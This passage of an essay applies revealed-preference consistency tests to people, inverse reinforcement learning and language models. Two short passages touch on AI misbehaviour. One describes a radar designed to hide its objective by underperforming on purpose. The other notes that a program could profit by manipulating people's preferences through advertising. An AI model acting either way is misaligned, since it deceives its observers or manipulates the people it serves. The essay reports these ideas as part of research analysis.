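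In a similar test, Nitsch and colleagues had people complete two sets of 40 rounds, then showed them ten of their choices from each set, picked at random, and let them revise these. If the violations were slips, revision should have made the choices more consistent. Instead, the average CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one set and 0.013 in the other. Revision had made choices more consistent in an earlier experiment by Breig and Feldman, and Nitsch and colleagues suggest that its effect depends on how the screen presents the choices.

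The negative result fits the preference-change explanation, since people who revise only some of their choices to match today's tastes may well become less consistent. But the evidence is weak, because the CCEI depends on the worst conflict, and people often couldn't fix that conflict when only a quarter of their choices were open to revision. They also had no way of knowing which choices conflicted. A better test would show people two of their conflicting choices and ask whether they want to change either. Someone who had made a mistake should want to correct it, while someone whose tastes had changed could reasonably keep both choices.

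Nitsch and colleagues presented the same kind of decision about sharing money as a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles. A person's taste for sharing should not depend on the format. Reliability across formats was 0.37 to 0.41, slightly lower than within a format. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from difficulty with the display, but the difference could be due to chance.

Practice seems to help. Chen, Liu and colleagues presented the rounds of the risk task in random order, so the later budgets were unlikely to be easier. The average score rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second, which we would expect if people make fewer mistakes as they learn the task. But the test the researchers had applied to spring and autumn groceries also showed that preferences differed between the two halves. People may have been discovering what they wanted during the task, in which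 case both explanations are partly right.

More time to decide could also reduce mistakes. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.075 between response times and scores, but their subjects chose their own pace, and people who find the task difficult may take longer and still do badly. An experimenter would have to assign time limits at random to find out whether more time helps.

The same goes for incentives. When Choi and colleagues' subjects chose 40 blue and 20 red tokens instead of 20 blue and 60 red, they gave up 10 tokens on average, or 2.50 euros. Only one round in 25 was paid, so the expected cost of the mistake was 10 cents, and a sensible person might not think hard to save that much. If randomly assigned higher stakes made people more consistent, carelessness would be the more likely cause of the inconsistency, because a larger prize is no obvious reason for tastes to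 become steadier. Nitsch and colleagues found low reliability with both real and hypothetical payments, but the experiments they compared differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of money.

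## Inferring objectives from flawed behaviour in machine learning

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they want a computer to learn what a person wants by watching their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. The reward function, which researchers usually write themselves, gives each action in each situation a number. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it, with economists, who try to recover it from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, which is closer to the economists' task, a program observes someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so.

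In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a program can learn without that assumption.

### Planners and rewards

A policy describes what a person would do in every situation. A planner is whatever turns the person's reward function into a policy, including their skill, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner and R the reward function, the policy is p(R). The observer sees the policy and has to work out both p and R.

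Armstrong and Mindermann make inferring the reward function as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the whole policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

Suppose that every afternoon someone can take an apple or a banana, and always takes the apple. At least three explanations fit.

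| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for banana | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | An apple |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A banana |
| Takes the apple whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

The method behind the explanation in the top row can explain any behaviour, although the explanation looks natural here. The observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so the person counts as a perfect planner. If someone mistypes a password, for example, the observer would conclude that they wanted to mistype it.

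Watching more choices doesn't help. If the person also takes apples over pears and pears over bananas, they could be a perfect planner who likes apples best and bananas least, or a planner with the opposite tastes who always picks the option they like less. Both would make the same consistent choices, so consistency doesn't favour either explanation.

A helper who always brings an apple loses nothing if the top row is right, but loses one unit of reward if the middle row is right. A helper who tosses a coin loses half a unit on average in both cases, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

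### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

A program that produces a planner and a reward function that fit the policy needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, to produce the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy also needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three pairs in the table, for example "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

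Reversing an explanation is just as easy, because negating both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who is good at pursuing money from someone who wants to be poor and is very bad at becoming so.

The explanation we would accept is probably more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what someone would pay for chocolate, but not how much of that price is due to the irrelevant digits.

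This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on it. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program.

Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three pairs in the table, but an observer could still use one pair in some situations and another in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function however they liked.

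### What prices add

For the fruit shopper, the situations are Monday and Friday, with their different prices, and the actions are the bundles the shopper could buy. A GARP test assumes that the planner always picks the best affordable bundle and that the reward depends only on the bundle, not the day. The two purchases contradict each other, so no such reward function fits both days.

GARP can fail because of these restrictions, and in practice it often does. Letting the reward depend on the day gives the preference-change explanation, and letting the planner waste money gives the inefficiency explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann allow both, so no behaviour could contradict their framework.

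Economists also exclude the perverse planner by assumption. They assume that more fruit is better, which is an assumption about the reward function. Without it, they couldn't tell a shopper who always buys the worst affordable bundle from an efficient shopper with the reverse ranking, whatever the prices.

With restrictions like these, inverse reinforcement learning can be used to test the assumption that an agent maximises a utility function. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies Afriat's theorem to a radar that adapts to what it is tracking. A drone's manoeuvres serve as prices, and the radar's responses serve as bundles. The observer first checks whether any utility function could account for the responses, and only then estimates the set of functions that could. Krishnamurthy also considers how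 to design a radar that hides its objective by acting less intelligently than it could. Such a radar might fail the test by design, rather than through error or a change in its objective.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet we often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so people evidently share some of these assumptions.

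A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone takes an apple over a banana nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so the apple's value exceeds the banana's by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. This assumption excludes the perverse planner, because better options are always more likely. It works well when mistakes are random. But if someone always takes whatever is at the front of the shelf, a program based on this assumption will assign a high value to whatever the shop puts there. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that instead allows for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimates them together with the person's preferences.

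Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, makes a similar assumption about an AI system that chooses on someone's behalf. The system sometimes follows the person's utilities and otherwise follows its own. In both cases, it chooses each option with a probability equal to that option's share of the total utility on the menu. Suppose the person's utilities are 3 for an apple and 1 for a banana, the system's are 1 for the apple and 3 for the banana, and the system follows the person's utilities 80% of the time. It then picks the apple with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

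A researcher who sees both the person's choices and the system's choices from enough different menus can recover both sets of utilities and the 80% rate at which the system follows the person, provided the two sets differ. If only the system's choices are visible, the researcher can usually recover two sets of utilities when there are at least four options, but can't tell which set is the person's, because swapping the sets and changing the 80% to 20% would produce the same behaviour.

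Looking at how a decision-maker reaches a choice could help us infer what she wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. The opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She is rational in both cases. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. Even then, we would have to know that the program's variables meant what their names suggested, and the parts of a human brain don't come with such names.

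The choice of assumption matters most when a program can influence the people it observes. Suppose a program shows manipulative advertisements and people buy the product. If it assumes that people always choose well, it will infer that they now want the product. If it assumes that their preferences stayed the same, it should infer that the advertisements caused them to make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program might gain by overriding people's preferences even if it assigns a low probability to the first explanation, because it could give people new preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

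An assumption about the planner can improve predictions even when it is false. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used 50,000 simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP to train a forecasting model. They then predicted the choices of the 154 people who had divided tokens among three accounts, most of whom violated GARP. The model's error was 31% lower for the next choice, and 17 to 18% lower over the next 5 to 15 choices, than that of the same model without this training. This improvement doesn't favour either explanation of the violations, because two explanations that produce the same policy make the same predictions and differ only in what would help the person.

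### Language models and the budget task

Researchers have also begun to treat AI systems as the consumers. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied a GARP test to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including answers to questions. The model made 25 budget decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing and food. It scored higher than the 347 people who took part in a parallel experiment.

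Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models from 2024 and early 2025. The risk task resembled the token experiment of Choi and colleagues, with 25 rounds and 100 points to divide between two accounts at varying exchange rates. In the sharing task, one account belonged to someone else. They ran each version 100 times per model. Normally they asked one question at a time and kept the earlier conversation visible. In one variation they put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and in another they offered a list of 21 divisions instead of letting the model name any number.

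| Average CCEI in the risk task | One question at a time | All questions at once | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

Human averages in comparable risk experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. By that standard, Qwen, one of the two small models, could look very consistent or very inconsistent, depending on the layout of the questions. In the sharing task, Llama's score similarly fell from 0.968 to 0.756 when it received all the questions at once. The multiple-choice list might itself create some violations, like the paper towels and soap that came only in whole units. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 with the same list, so it can't account for much of the fall in the small models' scores.

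Models, like people, can get a perfect score by following a simple rule. A model that always puts 50 points in each account scores 1, and so does one that always puts everything in the account with the better exchange rate, although these rules imply very different attitudes to risk.

Larger hypothetical stakes made Qwen less consistent in both tasks. If its inconsistency came from carelessness, we would expect larger stakes to make it more consistent. But the model receives no money, so it isn't clear that stakes should affect its effort.

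Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. No persona significantly changed a model's consistency in any of 112 comparisons. In separate games about sharing, cooperation and risk, however, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in about 36% of 280 comparisons. These results suggest that a persona can change a model's apparent preferences without making its choices less consistent, although they come from different tasks.

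Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite for consistency. A basic agent had an average CCEI of 0.916, but an agent given the role of economist scored 0.298 and one given the role of biotechnology expert scored 0.127. Each agent kept one role, so a change of role can't explain the low scores. The figures need some caution because Wen reports an average of 0.873 for the GPT model in the 2023 study, whereas Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports averages above 0.997 for the same model in all four areas.

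Other tests compare answers to different kinds of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge what a described person would prefer. In some questions the model estimates what an item is worth to that person, and in others it compares two items offered at listed prices. If a jacket is worth 50 dollars to someone and a pair of shoes 30, then shoes for 15 are a better deal than a jacket for 45, by 10 dollars. The models' answers to the two kinds of question did not fit a single set of values. The described person's tastes were the same throughout, so a change in those tastes can't explain the inconsistency.

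*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction in choices between investments. A model can respond coherently to economic content, such as risk and return, and still be influenced by economically irrelevant features. A test with fixed wording measures only the coherence.

### One role at a time

Andrews proposes using revealed preference tests to evaluate and train language models. A researcher generates budgets, asks the model to choose, and calculates a penalty of 1 − CCEI. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test only compares the model's choices with one another.

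The penalty is a problem because users legitimately ask the same model to act for different people. Suppose a researcher tells a model to shop for an apple lover at Monday's prices and for a banana lover at Friday's. It buys (4, 2) and then (2, 4), as each person would want. Together, the purchases have a CCEI of 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. Training the model to reduce this penalty would teach it to ignore its instructions.

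Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role within each batch of questions and testing consistency only within the batch. The researcher can still use many roles and settings, such as groceries in one batch and retirement savings in another. This way, a change of preferences that the researcher assigned doesn't count as inconsistency.

For differences in wording, Andrews suggests describing the same budgets in several ways within a batch and counting any GARP violations that result. Two different answers to the same budget don't violate GARP by themselves, but they can in combination with answers to other budgets.

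These rules allow a new role, but not a new wording, to change the model's preferences. They are normative assumptions of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. The distinction seems right for most purposes, although wording can carry information about a role. For example, a question about "your life savings" may reasonably get a more cautious answer than one about "your account".

Andrews also deals with violations that leave the CCEI at 1, which require two bundles to cost exactly the same. Such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and budget. The last condition may not hold if the model can see its earlier answers, as it can in the main version of Wang and colleagues' experiment.

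Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how much weight to give it, and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test. Andrews accepts a more basic limit, that a model with a perfect score could still have terrible goals. The penalty is meant to supplement other training methods.

### Misreading the menu

Andrews's batches control for assigned changes of preference, but something other than poor optimisation could still cause a violation within a batch. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model a system that has one fixed ranking and always picks the best option it sees, but may misread the list of options. For example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the system recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

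In one of their examples, restated here with fruit, the system ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries. But it reads "apple" as banana, "banana" as cherry and "cherry" as apple.

| Menu offered | Menu as the system reads it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Banana | Banana |
| Banana | Cherry | Cherry |
| Cherry | Apple | Apple |
| Apple, banana | Banana, cherry | Banana |
| Banana, cherry | Cherry, apple | Apple |
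| Apple, cherry | Banana, apple | Apple |
| Apple, banana, cherry | Banana, cherry, apple | Apple |

The system has stable preferences and makes no mistake in applying them, but it picks the banana from a menu of apple and banana, and the apple from a menu of apple, banana and cherry. These two choices violate the weak axiom, so an observer might conclude that the system optimises badly or that its preferences changed.

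A person who relies on this system and shares its ranking still loses out, because they would sometimes get a banana when an apple was available. The shopper who misread a price loses out in a similar way. The remedy is to correct the labels, because changing the system's ranking or making it optimise harder would not stop the misreading.

Here an observer can discover the misreading from choices alone. When the only option is an apple, the system picks a banana, and the other one-item menus reveal the rest of the relabelling. Kops and Tsakas prove that whenever the misreading is a consistent relabelling like this, an observer can work out both the relabelling and the ranking from the choices.

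With weaker assumptions, the choices reveal less. If the observer assumes only that adding items to a menu never makes the system overlook something it would otherwise have seen, some records of choices still contradict the model, but several rankings may fit the rest. If the observer assumes only that the system sees nothing outside the menu, its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, because any record in which it picks from the menu fits the model if it saw only the item it picked.
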